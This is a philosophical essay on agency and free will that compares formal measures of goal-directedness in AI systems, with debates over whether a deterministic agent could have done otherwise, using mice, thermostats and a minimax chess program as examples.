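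The system must also have a chance to learn about a change before it settles on a policy. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program, whose policy no longer changes. This makes their test much stricter than Dennett's interpretivism, which allows a finished program to be a believer.

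### Degrees of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score. The score measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The observer needs the system's policy or a record of its behaviour, a goal expressed as a utility function (a number for each outcome), and an environment in which to run other policies.

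For every level of success that is possible, she finds the most random policy that reaches it, so that she assumes nothing about the system beyond its level of success. She then picks the policy from this collection that best predicts the system. For a single decision, the score is

average of log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1 / number of actions).

For several decisions, she adds up these differences. For example, a mouse that sees cheese on one side goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model assigns this move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual choice is about −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

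MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a windy grid beside a cliff. The score fell as they made the policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the policy was still the best possible. Many policies would reach an easy target, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying to. When they let the observer consider other goals, the score stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest part of the target and so looked as if it wanted that particular part.

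The observer can rule out goals like the music box's by leaving the system's own actions out of the outcomes she considers. If she includes them, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would teach us little. If the observer overlooks the outcome the system is pursuing, the score will be misleadingly low, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

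### The choice of frame

All of these tests leave something for the observer to choose, such as a list of devices, a set of variables or whether to count the designers as part of the system. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a definition under which a system must meet several conditions to have agency, including adaptivity. They conclude that whether a thermostat has agency depends on a choice of reference frame, and they expect this to hold for any definition of agency. Kenton and colleagues say that their own diagrams also depend on which variables are included. If the experimenters leave the cheese out of the model, for instance, the mouse's position will appear as its goal.

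Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that the intentional stance makes agency a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. They also think that behaviour is a poor guide to agency, since even the best poker player can lose with bad cards. They instead sort systems into three classes by how they process information. Class I systems turn inputs directly into outputs and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states but follow fixed rules. Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done. They think that only Class III systems can be agents, but that being in Class III is not enough to make a system an agent.

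Classifying systems this way still requires a choice of frame. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang thermostat also switches the heating fully on or off. We can also describe a program that changes its own rules as one with a fixed rule and a larger memory that holds its current settings. Any learning program on an ordinary computer fits both descriptions, so the line between Class II and Class III depends on what we count as a rule and as memory.

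Something can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A car's speed relative to the road differs from its speed relative to another moving car, but each has a correct value. Similarly, once we have decided whether to count a thermostat's designers as part of the system, we can find out by experiment whether the system adapts. People may have good reasons to choose different frames. A developer who can retrain a program has a reason to include its training, while a user who has only the finished program may not.

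### Goals, beliefs and mistakes

Even with an agreed frame, behaviour leaves a system's goals open. Here are two descriptions of a mouse:

- It wants the cheese and always chooses the best way to get it.
- It wants to avoid the cheese and always chooses the worst way to avoid it.

The two descriptions predict the same move in every situation, so watching the mouse for longer or moving the cheese doesn't help us decide between them. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally that behaviour alone does not determine both a system's goals and how rational it is. Simplicity hardly helps either, since the second description just reverses both the goal and the rule for choosing.

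MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the mouse the same score for wanting the cheese as for wanting to avoid it. They point out that an observer could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance at a goal. But to conclude from the signed score that the mouse wants the cheese, the observer has to assume that it does better than chance at getting what it wants. Kenton and colleagues make the stronger assumption that agents always choose the best policy. Anyone taking Dennett's intentional stance also starts by assuming that the system is rational. These tests can therefore show that the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, but the conclusion that it likes cheese relies partly on an assumption. This is no problem with real mice, because we know a lot about what animals need. We have less such background knowledge about a new machine.

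Beliefs cause a similar problem because, as McGregor and colleagues note, choices don't reveal preferences unless we know what the chooser believes. A mouse that goes right may want the cheese and believe it is on the right, or it may want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the left. An experimenter can make one of these explanations less likely by letting the mouse see where the cheese is, but then she has to assume that the mouse believes what it sees.

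### Watching and intervening

Imagine three mice in a maze. One always turns right, another turns towards the smell of cheese, and the third has learned which way to turn to get cheese and would relearn if the cheese moved. If the cheese is always on the right, all three turn right every time, and you couldn't tell them apart even from a very long record of their movements.

Experimenters can identify the mouse that always turns right by putting the cheese on the left. To tell the other two apart, they have to change what turning does, for example with ice that makes each mouse slide the opposite way, and give the mice time to learn. The mouse that follows the smell will keep turning toward the cheese and sliding away from it, while the other will learn to turn away from the cheese so that it slides toward it.

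This is the difference between observational and interventional evidence. The formula of Orseau and colleagues needs only a record of behaviour, so it can't distinguish the mice until their recorded behaviour differs. MacDermott and colleagues need to be able to run other policies in the environment, but they score the system only on the situations it actually meets. Two nearly identical policies can therefore get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate a system's true goals from those that fit its behaviour only in familiar conditions.

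McGregor and colleagues assume an observer who knows a system's whole policy, and so already knows how each mouse responds to every sequence of inputs. She couldn't normally learn this just by watching, because many of those sequences would never come up unless she produced them. Producing them is much easier with software, since an experimenter can restart a program as often as she likes and change one thing each time.

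Block's machine looks up every reply in an enormous table. No experiment of this kind would detect such a machine if its table covered the experiment. Researchers would have to look inside it, as they have begun to do with networks that play games.

### Other actions in the same situation

Each test supports some claims about what would have happened if things had been different. These claims differ in which conditions change and which stay the same.

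| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | The system's surroundings, with its behaviour there predicted by the model that fits best | The goal, or the device's rule |
| McGregor and colleagues | The inputs | The whole policy |
| Kenton and colleagues | The effects of actions, with the system able to learn about them | The goal, and the choice of the best policy for it |
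| MacDermott and colleagues | The policy, which the observer replaces with others | The environment and the utility function |

None of these is the claim that a fixed system could have acted otherwise in exactly the same situation. An experimenter can put the mouse on the left and use a causal model to predict what would happen next, but she could do the same with a rock, and that wouldn't show that the rock could have gone left.

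The probabilities in the models don't show that a system could have done otherwise. In the invented example, the observer assumes that the robot takes a wrong turn one time in ten. She can assume this even of a deterministic robot if she can't predict its mistakes, and that robot will make the same turn every time someone restarts it in exactly the same state with the same inputs. McGregor and colleagues also allow policies that are themselves random. A system with such a policy could have done otherwise on the narrow reading, but because of its randomness and not because anyone can ascribe goals to it. Without limits on memory or other resources, a goal can single out only deterministic policies.

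Kenton and colleagues also assume that an agent changes its policy only for a reason. If two policies are equally good, it always picks the same one. So their procedure works best with agents that reliably adopt the same policy in the same circumstances.

On the broad reading, their test does support the claim that the mouse would have gone left if it had learned that the cheese was usually there. The formal measures of intention that researchers use to judge blame rely on similar comparisons. A thermostat would also have acted differently if the room had been warmer. But unlike the mouse, it would not have acted differently at the same temperature just because the heater had started to cool the room.

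## Can anything deterministic have done otherwise?

On the narrow reading, it follows from the definition of determinism alone that nothing deterministic could have done otherwise. Compatibilists often reply that people rarely use "could have" in this narrow sense. Peter van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, thinks this reply misunderstands incompatibilists, who try to argue for the narrow reading rather than assume it.

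He points out that "could have" can mean two things. A politician may tell an aide, "You could have ended my career," because the aide spoke carelessly to reporters who luckily failed to notice. The politician means that it might have happened. But if the aide knew about a secret bank account and kept quiet, the politician means that the aide was able to do it. Incompatibilists start from this ordinary kind of ability, which people ascribe every day without thinking about exact prior states, and argue that nobody would have it if determinism were true.

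### The consequence argument

The best-known argument of this kind is in van Inwagen's *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975). Philosophers call it the consequence argument because its premise is that what people do in a deterministic world is a consequence of the laws of nature and the remote past.

Van Inwagen imagines a judge who can spare a condemned man by raising his right hand at time T. The judge thinks it over calmly, under no pressure, and is neither drugged nor paralysed. He keeps his hand down, and the man dies.

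Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge was born, P a complete description of the world at T, and L all the laws of physics joined into one statement. To "render" a statement false is to bring about conditions that are enough to make it false. The premises are:

1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
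3. Given (2), if the judge could have raised his hand, he could have rendered P false.
4. If he could have rendered P false, and P₀ and L together entail P, he could have rendered "P₀ and L" false.
5. If he could have rendered "P₀ and L" false, he could have rendered L false.
6. He could not have rendered L false.

Suppose that determinism is true and that the judge could have raised his hand. Premises 1 to 5 then imply that he could have rendered the laws of physics false, which contradicts premise 6. So if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand. The same reasoning applies to any agent and any act the agent didn't perform.

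The first premise follows from the definition of determinism. The second is true because P describes the whole world at T, including the judge's lowered hand. The third is true because raising his hand would be enough to make P false. The fourth relies on the logical rule that if one statement entails another, anything that makes the entailed statement false also makes the first statement false.

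To support premise 5, van Inwagen joins two statements, that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and that he never visits Alaska. If both are true, he can make the pair false only by going to Alaska, because he can't change what happened to the Armada. Likewise, the judge cannot make P₀ false, so he could make "P₀ and L" false only by making L false.

Van Inwagen thinks that the whole dispute depends on premise 6. Suppose that nothing ever travels faster than light, but that a physicist can build an accelerator that would push protons to twice the speed of light. She never builds it because it would cost too much. It would still be true that nothing ever travels faster than light, but van Inwagen says it would not be a law, because nobody can perform an experiment that would show a law to be false.

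He limits the argument to laws that are not about the voluntary behaviour of rational agents, and leaves open whether determinism based on laws about such behaviour would be compatible with free will. Fischer reports in *van Inwagen on Free Will* that the later book *An Essay on Free Will* strengthened premise 2 to the claim that it is not possible that the judge raises his hand and P is true.

The argument is valid, so a compatibilist who thinks the judge could have raised his hand has to reject a premise or show that some expression, most obviously "could have", changes its meaning within the argument.

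### "If he had chosen to"

The English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed an account of "could have" in *Ethics* (1912). He said that he could have walked a mile in 20 minutes that morning but could not have run two miles in five, although he had done neither. The difference, he suggested, is that he would have walked the mile if he had chosen to. Philosophers call this the conditional analysis of ability. Determinists can accept it because a different choice would have been a different cause, and they expect different causes to have different effects.

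Austin's *Ifs and Cans* (1956) objects that the "if" in "I can if I choose" doesn't state a condition. "I panted if I ran" implies that if I didn't pant, I didn't run, but "I can if I choose" doesn't imply that if I can't, I don't choose to. It implies that I can, whether I choose to or not. Austin compares it with "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them," since the biscuits are there even if you don't. But he accepts that ruling out an analysis of "could have" as "would have, if" needs a separate argument.

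Austin also finds something odd in Moore's example of a ship that could have gone faster. Moore takes this to mean that the ship would have gone faster if its officers had chosen. The officers make that choice, not the ship, and Austin remarks that nobody seriously wants to ascribe free will to inanimate objects. A conditional about someone else's choice can therefore be true of a machine without implying that the machine chooses anything.

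The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised a more serious problem, which concerns people who are unable to make the choice. Chisholm describes a murderer who would have held his fire if he had chosen to, but who could not have chosen to. It seems wrong to say that he could have held his fire. In Lehrer's example, someone offers a bowl of red sweets to a man who has a pathological horror of them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and who can't bring himself to choose one. His hand works normally, so he would take one if he chose to. Moore's analysis therefore implies that he could have taken a sweet, but it seems that he couldn't.

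List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, makes the same point with the example of a drug addict for whom even trying to resist is too hard. He also quotes Moore's admission that his own theory doesn't claim that people are ever able to choose differently.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whose book List is discussing, tries to repair the analysis by adding a second conditional. For an addict to have been able to do otherwise, it must be true that he would have acted otherwise if he had chosen to, and that he would have chosen to if he had wanted to badly enough. The second conditional may be false for a severe addict, in which case the analysis correctly implies that he could not have done otherwise. But we can then ask whether he could have wanted to badly enough, and answering with a third conditional raises the same question again. List also argues that both conditionals can be true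 even when it was strictly impossible for the person to do otherwise, because they describe what would happen in situations that differ from the actual one. He prefers to look for alternatives among the possibilities that a person's beliefs, goals and circumstances leave open.

Van Inwagen has a more general reply to the conditional analysis. If we replace every "could have" in his premises with one of Moore's conditionals and all the premises are still true, his argument still works. If one of them becomes false, he says, that premise is a counterexample to the analysis, because he has already given reasons to accept the original premise. This reply is only as strong as those reasons, and a compatibilist who is surer of Moore's analysis than of premise 5 can instead argue from the analysis that premise 5 is false. But few people can be very sure of Moore's analysis after Lehrer's example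 of the sweets.

### Two ways to falsify a law

In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), David Lewis answers the consequence argument without analysing ability. He argues that "could have rendered false" has a weak and a strong sense, and that neither makes all the premises true.

- In the strong sense, the judge could have rendered a statement false if he was able to do something such that his act, or something that his act caused, would have made it false.
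- In the weak sense, it is enough that he was able to do something such that, if he had done it, the statement would have been false. Something else may have made it false.

Lewis considers what would have happened in a deterministic world if the judge had raised his hand. Either the whole past would have been different, or some event would have broken one of the actual laws. Lewis thinks the second is more plausible. A moment before T, a few neurons in the judge's brain would have fired when the actual laws say they should not, and his hand would then have gone up in the normal way. Lewis calls such an event a miracle, meaning only that it breaks the actual laws.

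In the strong sense, premise 5 is then false. The raised hand would contradict "P₀ and L", which entails that the hand stays down. But raising it would not break a law or cause anything else to break one, because the miracle would already have happened. In the weak sense, premise 6 is false, because the judge was able to do something such that, if he had done it, L would have been false. Lewis thinks this sounds absurd only when we confuse the weak sense with the strong one. The physicist's accelerator would itself cause protons to break the speed limit, so van Inwagen's example supports premise 6 only in the strong sense.

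Van Inwagen objects that Lewis's view gives ordinary people the ability to perform miracles. Graham (2017) defends Lewis in *Thinking about Free Will*, a review of van Inwagen's essays. Graham argues that just as breaking a window means doing something that causes it to break, performing a miracle would mean causing one or doing something that is itself a miracle. The judge would do neither. Graham thinks our intuitions about what people can't do to the laws and the past concern only what they can't cause.

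Graham supports this with the example of Alice, who has a button in front of her and no desire to press it. She says that she was able to press it, and that if she had, she would have wanted to just beforehand. So she was able to do something, and if she had done it, the recent past would have been slightly different, even though she can't cause changes in the past. Graham acknowledges that van Inwagen would disagree, since van Inwagen holds that Alice was not able to press the button because she had no desire to, and that people are rarely able to do anything other than what they do. Graham finds it more plausible that we don't lose an ability whenever we lack the desire to use it.

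Most people would probably agree with Graham about Alice, but her case supports Lewis only indirectly, because we all know people whose desires might easily have been different, whereas nobody has experienced a broken law of nature. Graham calls Lewis's reply decisive, but adds that it undermines an argument for incompatibilism without proving compatibilism. Lewis shows that the judge's ability to raise his hand would not have absurd consequences, but we still need a reason to think that the judge has this ability.

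Lewis thought of laws as the best summary of what actually happens. Beebee, another compatibilist, argues in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* that on this view he can't rule out that people have the ability to perform miracles. She denies that free action in a deterministic world would require this ability, and thinks that a broadly conditional account of ability would solve the problem.

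Lewis was working on an account of ability before he died in 2001. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle explain his surviving outline in *Nihil Obstat*. In it, a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it, and an obstacle is a "robust preventer". The word "robust" matters because in a deterministic world something always ensures that people don't do what they don't do, even if it is only a lack of interest. Lewis needed to count the horror of red sweets as an obstacle but not Alice's indifference to the button.

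### Abilities and fragile glasses

A glass can sit in a cupboard for fifty years and then melt in a fire without ever breaking. If determinism is true, the state of the world long before the glass existed ensured that it would never break. The glass was still fragile, because fragility is a disposition, and a thing can have a disposition without ever showing it.

Several compatibilists think that abilities are also dispositions, or bundles of them. Kadri Vihvelin (1989), in *Ability and Being Able to Do Otherwise*, argued that compatibilists should keep the claim that people in a deterministic world can do otherwise. She developed a dispositional account in *Free Will Demystified* (2004). Roughly, a person is able to do something if she has certain internal features and, if she tried to do it and kept those features, they and her trying would together cause her to do it. The judge had a healthy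 arm and brain and knew how to raise his hand. He had these features at T whether or not determinism is true, just as the glass was fragile.

Vihvelin's requirement that the agent keep the features underlying her ability deals with a problem for simple conditionals. Suppose that a guard will inject a swimmer with a paralysing drug the moment she decides to dive in. She would fail if she tried to swim, but she is able to swim until the injection. Philosophers call such cases "finkish" because the ability disappears when someone tests it. (Harry Frankfurt used similar interveners, who never have to act, to argue that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise.) On Vihvelin's account, the swimmer has the ability because she would swim if she tried and the drug didn't change her body.

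Masks cause a different problem. If someone packs the glass in thick foam, it won't break when it falls, but it is as fragile as before, because the foam only masks its fragility. Similarly, a strong swimmer who sees a child drowning but is locked in a boathouse still knows how to swim, though he could not have saved the child. A dispositional account therefore also has to require that nothing masked the agent's ability on that occasion.

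Masked abilities are harder to identify when the mask is inside the person. Suppose the swimmer is free to leave the boathouse but is so terrified of deep water that he can't make himself jump. If his terror only masks his ability, as foam masks fragility, he keeps the ability to save the child, just as Lehrer's man keeps the ability to take a sweet. If it removes the ability, we need a way to tell this kind of fear from an ordinary reluctance to get wet. Vihvelin could say that the swimmer has the ability to swim but lacks the ability to choose to, and that the second ability is also a disposition, perhaps to choose differently in response to good reasons.

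An incompatibilist may still wonder whether the state of the world before a person's birth is one more mask on that person's ability to do otherwise. The comparison with a glass suggests that it isn't. Foam keeps a glass from breaking when it falls, but determinism doesn't, and most glasses that fall on stone floors in a deterministic world will break. The comparison shows that something in a deterministic world can have a disposition it doesn't manifest. But a glass has no choice about whether it breaks, so a compatibilist has to argue separately that this is the kind of ability people have when they choose.

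### The missed putt again

Austin originally used his missed putt as an argument against conditional analyses, which take "I could have holed it" to mean "I would have holed it if I had tried". Austin did try and missed, but he still believed he could have holed it.

A small calculation shows why his insistence on conditions "as they precisely were" conflicts with his appeal to further experiments. Suppose he takes ten more putts and holes nine. On one hypothesis, each putt has a 90 per cent chance of going in even with everything held fixed. On the other, every putt is deterministic, but the grass, the wind and his stance vary from one putt to the next in such a way that 90 per cent of the combinations lead to success. If the putts are independent, the probability of exactly nine successes is the same on both hypotheses:

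10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.39.

The experiment therefore gives us no reason to prefer either hypothesis. But on the first, he could have holed the original putt in exactly those conditions, and on the second he could not. His nine successes are excellent evidence that he putts well, but no evidence of what was possible in the exact conditions of his miss.

Austin suspected a conflict between two ways of thinking. A modern person assumes that something must have caused a golfer to miss a putt. According to the older beliefs that Austin found in the word "can", a human ability may sometimes fail for no reason. Austin didn't say which view we should give up. But anyone who wants to keep treating practice putts as evidence of what the golfer could have done has to mean that he could have holed the putt in similar conditions, rather than in precisely the same ones.

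### Dennett's "So what?"

Compatibilists can also deny that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) call this move "rather radical" because it looks close to denying free will. Dennett makes it in *I Could Not Have Done Otherwise—So What?* (1984). He opens with a remark from van Inwagen's 1975 paper that almost all philosophers think a person is responsible only for what he could have refrained from doing. Dennett replies that this assumption has little support besides its popularity. His example is Martin Luther, who said he could do no other when he broke with the Church. Dennett thinks Luther was taking full responsibility, and that he can deserve credit or blame for what he did even if his conscience left him no alternative.

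Dennett then asks why anyone would want to know whether a person could have done otherwise. He argues that the purpose can't be to learn whether the person could have acted differently in exactly the same state, because nobody does or could investigate this. A person's brain changes with everything that happens to it, so the person is never in the same state twice. The answer might also depend on tiny physical events that no one could detect afterwards. If responsibility depended on this narrow reading, we would never know whether anyone had been responsible for anything.

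He thinks people ask the question to learn about the future. When someone does something terrible, we want to know whether it was a fluke or whether they would do the same sort of thing in a wide range of similar circumstances. We may also want to know whether criticism would make them less likely to do it again. People who ask the question about themselves may be trying to decide whether to change their habits. In all these cases, the useful evidence comes from circumstances that differ from the original ones.

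On this account, the question makes just as much sense for a machine that everybody agrees is deterministic. Suppose a delivery robot drives into a pond. Its engineers already know that it would do so again from the exact same state, but that doesn't help them repair it. They want to know whether an unusual combination of glare and wet leaves caused the error, or whether the robot generally mistakes water for tarmac. If small changes in the light would have kept it on the path, it could have done otherwise in the sense that matters for repairing it.

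Some incompatibilists would see this as a reason to reject the account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people in a deterministic world may deliberate, choose and affect what happens, but are responsible for their actions only in the way a chess-playing computer is responsible for its moves. People who hold this view can agree with Dennett about what engineers should investigate and still think human freedom requires more.

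### Usefulness and truth

Van Inwagen had already answered a similar argument in 1975. Some philosophers argue that we have everyday criteria for deciding whether a person could have done otherwise, such as whether he was tied up or threatened. They say that knowing how to apply these criteria is knowing what the words mean, and that none of the criteria involves determinism. They conclude that anyone who thinks determinism conflicts with the ability to do otherwise must be confused.

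Van Inwagen replies by imagining people who believe that God foresees every act and that no foreseen act is free. Their doctrine obviously rules out free will, yet our everyday criteria for free will don't mention it either. Two claims can therefore conflict even if the tests people use for one never mention the other. Similarly, people identified gold for centuries by its colour, weight and softness, without knowing that the number of protons in its atoms makes it gold.

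This is a good answer to anyone who infers from our practice alone that determinism is harmless. Dennett may be right that people ask about abilities to predict and improve behaviour, but the answers can still depend on facts nobody has checked. Van Inwagen also thinks these facts matter, because he holds that nothing can be anyone's fault if nobody can ever act differently.

But his answer doesn't show that determinism rules out ability. To show that, he needs the six premises, and Lewis has given a reason to doubt that they are all true in any single sense. The comparison with gold also has a weakness. People stopped calling some yellow metal gold when chemists discovered that it wasn't, but it is far from clear that golfers would stop saying "I could have holed that" if physicists convinced them that the world is deterministic.

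The accounts also differ in what someone would have to find out about a person or machine before saying that it could have done otherwise:

| Account of "could have done otherwise" | What someone must know to verify it |
|---|---|
| Narrow reading | Whether the exact prior state and the laws left another outcome possible. If the system is deterministic, they did not. |
| Moore's conditional analysis | What it would have done if it had chosen differently. |
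| Michael Moore's two conditionals | The same, and what it would have chosen if it had wanted to badly enough. |
| Lewis's later account | Whether there was an obstacle to its doing otherwise, and which preventing causes count as obstacles. |
| Vihvelin's dispositional account | Which internal features it had, what they would cause if it tried, and whether anything masked the ability. |
| Dennett's practical question | How it behaves across a range of similar circumstances. |

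## Could a chess program have played a different move?

A chess program is a good test case for these accounts of "could have done otherwise", because anyone who has the code can find out what the program computed before it moved and what it would have computed if something had been different.

### A small search

Most traditional chess programs choose their moves by minimax search. The program generates its possible moves and the opponent's replies to each, then scores every resulting position, with higher scores being better for the program. It assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so each move gets the score of its lowest-scoring reply. The program plays the move with the highest score.

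Suppose that the program has three moves, A, B and C, and that the opponent has two replies to each.

1. The replies to A score 3 and 5. The opponent would choose the one that scores 3, so A is worth 3.
2. The first reply to B scores 2. Whatever the second reply would score, the opponent can hold B to 2 or less, and the program has already found a move worth 3. It drops B and never scores the second reply.
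3. The replies to C score 4 and 6, so C is worth 4, and the program plays it.

Programmers call the second step a cut-off. If *x* is the score that B's second reply would have received, B is worth min(2, *x*), which can't be more than 2. Cut-offs therefore save work without changing which move the program plays. Here the program skips only one score out of six, but in a real game it skips far more.

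Real programs look further ahead than this, but they can rarely search to the end of the game, so Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* proposed a formula for estimating how good a position is when the search stops early. The estimate can depend heavily on where the search stops. If it ends just after the program's queen has taken a pawn, the program seems to be a pawn ahead, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Had the program searched one move deeper, it might have played a different move. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's credits Hans Berliner with the first rigorous treatment of this "horizon effect".

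### Asking about A and B

The rules allowed the program to play A, and the program generated that move and scored both replies to it. It would also have played A if some of the scores had been different. For example, if C's first reply had scored 1 instead of 4, C would have been worth 1 at most, and A would have been the best move. The other numbers in this calculation are in the record of the search.

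B was also legal, but the program scored only the first of the two replies to it. If that reply had scored 9 instead of 2, the program would not have dropped B. It would have gone on to score the second reply, and B would have been worth min(9, *x*), where *x* is the second reply's score. The program would have played B if *x* is more than 4, and would still have played C if *x* is less than 4. So whether it would have played B in that case depends on *x*, which it never computed.

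*x* still has a definite value, because the scoring formula gives every position a score. The record of the search doesn't contain that value, but an engineer can find it by setting up the position and running the formula. Changing *x* alone would not have made the program choose B, since the first reply would still have limited B's score to 2.

So far we have changed one score from outside and left the rest alone, which is an intervention. We can more naturally imagine a program with a slightly different scoring formula, but changing the formula usually changes many scores at once. If extra weight on attacking the king raised the score of B's first reply from 2 to 6, it might also change *x* and the scores for A and C, and the engineer would have to work through the whole tree again.

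The order of the search also affects which replies the program scores. If it had started with C, it could have dropped A after the reply that scores 3 and B after the reply that scores 2. If it had started with B, it would have scored both of B's replies. It plays C in every case. How fully it considers a move can therefore depend on the order in which it lists its moves, which is awkward for anyone who wants to define its options as the moves it considers.

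### If the outputs were free

In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed a definition of "can" for systems of connected automata, which are simple machines whose next state depends on their current state and the signals they receive. McCarthy's draft *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988) explains the definition with the claim that one automaton can put another into state 7 by time 10, although it won't. This is true if some sequence of signals from the first automaton would put the second into state 7 by then, but the signals it actually sends will not. To test the claim, we disconnect the first automaton's outputs and send signals of our choice in their place.

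If *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state of everything outside the first automaton at time *t*, and *o*<sub>t</sub> is the signal it sends, then

*s*<sub>t+1</sub> = *f*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *o*<sub>t</sub>).

The automaton can bring about a state by time *n* if a sequence of signals *o*<sub>0</sub>, …, *o*<sub>n−1</sub> leads to it from the actual starting state. The definition doesn't include the rule that determines which signals the automaton really sends, so it makes no difference whether that rule is deterministic.

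By this definition, the chess program could have played B, because if we disconnect the search from the board and send B instead, the piece moves. But the same is true of any device connected to the board in the same way, however it selects its moves. Even Dennett's robotic doll, which always plays its highest card, could have played the six if its arm can put down any card it holds. The definition depends only on how a machine is connected to its surroundings, so it can't capture the difference Dennett saw between the doll and a careless bridge player.

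McCarthy had a practical reason for wanting such a definition. He imagines a robot that has to paint a ceiling and a stepladder. It should paint the ceiling first so that it doesn't get paint on its feet. But if it reasoned that a deterministic device can only do what it is fated to do, it would have no options to compare. McCarthy's definition of "can" lets it work out that both orders are possible and pick the better one without first predicting its own choice. An incompatibilist can agree that engineers should build robots this way, because an assumption may be useful for planning even if it is false.

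### Free will in two steps

McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, added a condition on what happens inside the machine. It must first compute its possible actions and their consequences, and then decide which consequences it prefers and act accordingly. For two actions *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> in a situation *s*, the second step is:

Choose(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, *s*) = *a*<sub>1</sub> if the agent prefers Result(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *s*) to Result(*a*<sub>2</sub>, *s*), and otherwise *a*<sub>2</sub>.

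In McCarthy's example, "greedy John" has one action that would leave him with two million dollars and another that would leave him with one million. From the first step, we know what each action leads to, but not which one John will take. McCarthy therefore calls this step a non-deterministic theory. Once we add that John prefers more money, we can deduce what he will do. In this way, a deterministic process can use a non-deterministic theory as a tool.

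The tool works because the results it describes are incomplete. McCarthy points out that the agent computes approximate situations rather than full states of the world. A chess program's description of the position leaves out the program's own state, which will determine the move, so the description rules out neither A nor B.

Chess programs have free will in McCarthy's sense, and he suggests the name "imitation free will" for anyone whose philosophy rules out calling it real. This kind of free will doesn't require consciousness of having choices, and he leaves praise and blame for a more complex theory. He thinks almost no animal behaviour qualifies, because the animal would have to compare consequences. A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly is probably just reacting. People often just react too, and McCarthy notes that practice is often meant to replace comparison with an automatic response.

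McCarthy disagrees with Dennett about whether free will requires complexity. The usual program for noughts and crosses is very simple, but it compares moves and so has free will in McCarthy's sense. The game has so few positions that another program could look up each move in a table. That program would play identically but would not have free will. Ken Thompson built real programs of this kind for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. Like Block, McCarthy cares about how a system produces its behaviour, but he still thinks that behaviour can be good evidence. In an experiment he proposes, an ape uses a lever to send a prize left or right, and six baffles with 64 possible settings then deflect it to the ape or to a rival. If the ape practises with 32 of the settings and then succeeds with the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it can predict the bounces.

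Gary Drescher, another computer scientist, similarly distinguishes situation-action machines, which follow rules such as "in situation X, do A", from choice machines, which work out what each action would lead to and take the one whose outcome they value most. In his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he argues that such choices can occur in a deterministic universe. He and McCarthy give good reasons to accept that a searching program has options, in the sense that it represents them. Whether it was able to take any option except the one it took is a further question.

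### Legal moves and reachable states

The blog post *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005) quotes the AI professor David McAllester, who says that a computer "could" move a pawn to king four in the sense that "it is a legal option for the computer to do x". He compares a person who hasn't decided yet with a chess computer that hasn't finished its calculation. The computer's move is already determined, but it still has options, and McAllester thinks free will is just having options.

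One reader objected that a thrown rock would then have free will, because it has the "option" of flying in another direction. McAllester could answer that a rock has no legal moves and evaluates nothing, but evaluation is an extra requirement. If only legality matters, a program that always plays the first legal move on its list has as many options as a world champion. A program whose author forgot to include castling would also have castling as an option, although it would never castle. Another reader, an International Master, recalled telling McAllester that he usually considers only two or three moves. If only the moves a player considers count as options, a beginner who looks at every move may have more options than he does.

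Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, starts from simple planning programs, which begin with the current state and collect the states they could reach by some series of actions. If such a program can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley "reachable". It has to treat all its basic actions as available, or it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky thinks that human brains do something similar, and that the sense of "I could" is how this label feels from the inside. On his account, "I could reach X" means "I could reach X by taking action Y, if I wanted". So a man who would never choose to jump off a cliff could still jump, although it may be physically impossible that he will.

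The words "if I wanted" bring back the conditional analysis, which has trouble with people who can't want to do otherwise. Yudkowsky accepts that he isn't using "could" in the incompatibilist's sense. He told his readers that choosing doesn't require that a different choice was physically possible.

One of those readers complained that this gains nothing, since we could also say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit if it wanted to be. But the path of Mars doesn't depend on anyone's calculations about other paths, whereas the chess program plays C only because it has worked out what would follow A. Yudkowsky argues that a decision algorithm can't find its answer without working out the results of actions it won't take. A program that looks up its moves in a table is an exception while it plays, although someone had to fill in the table beforehand.

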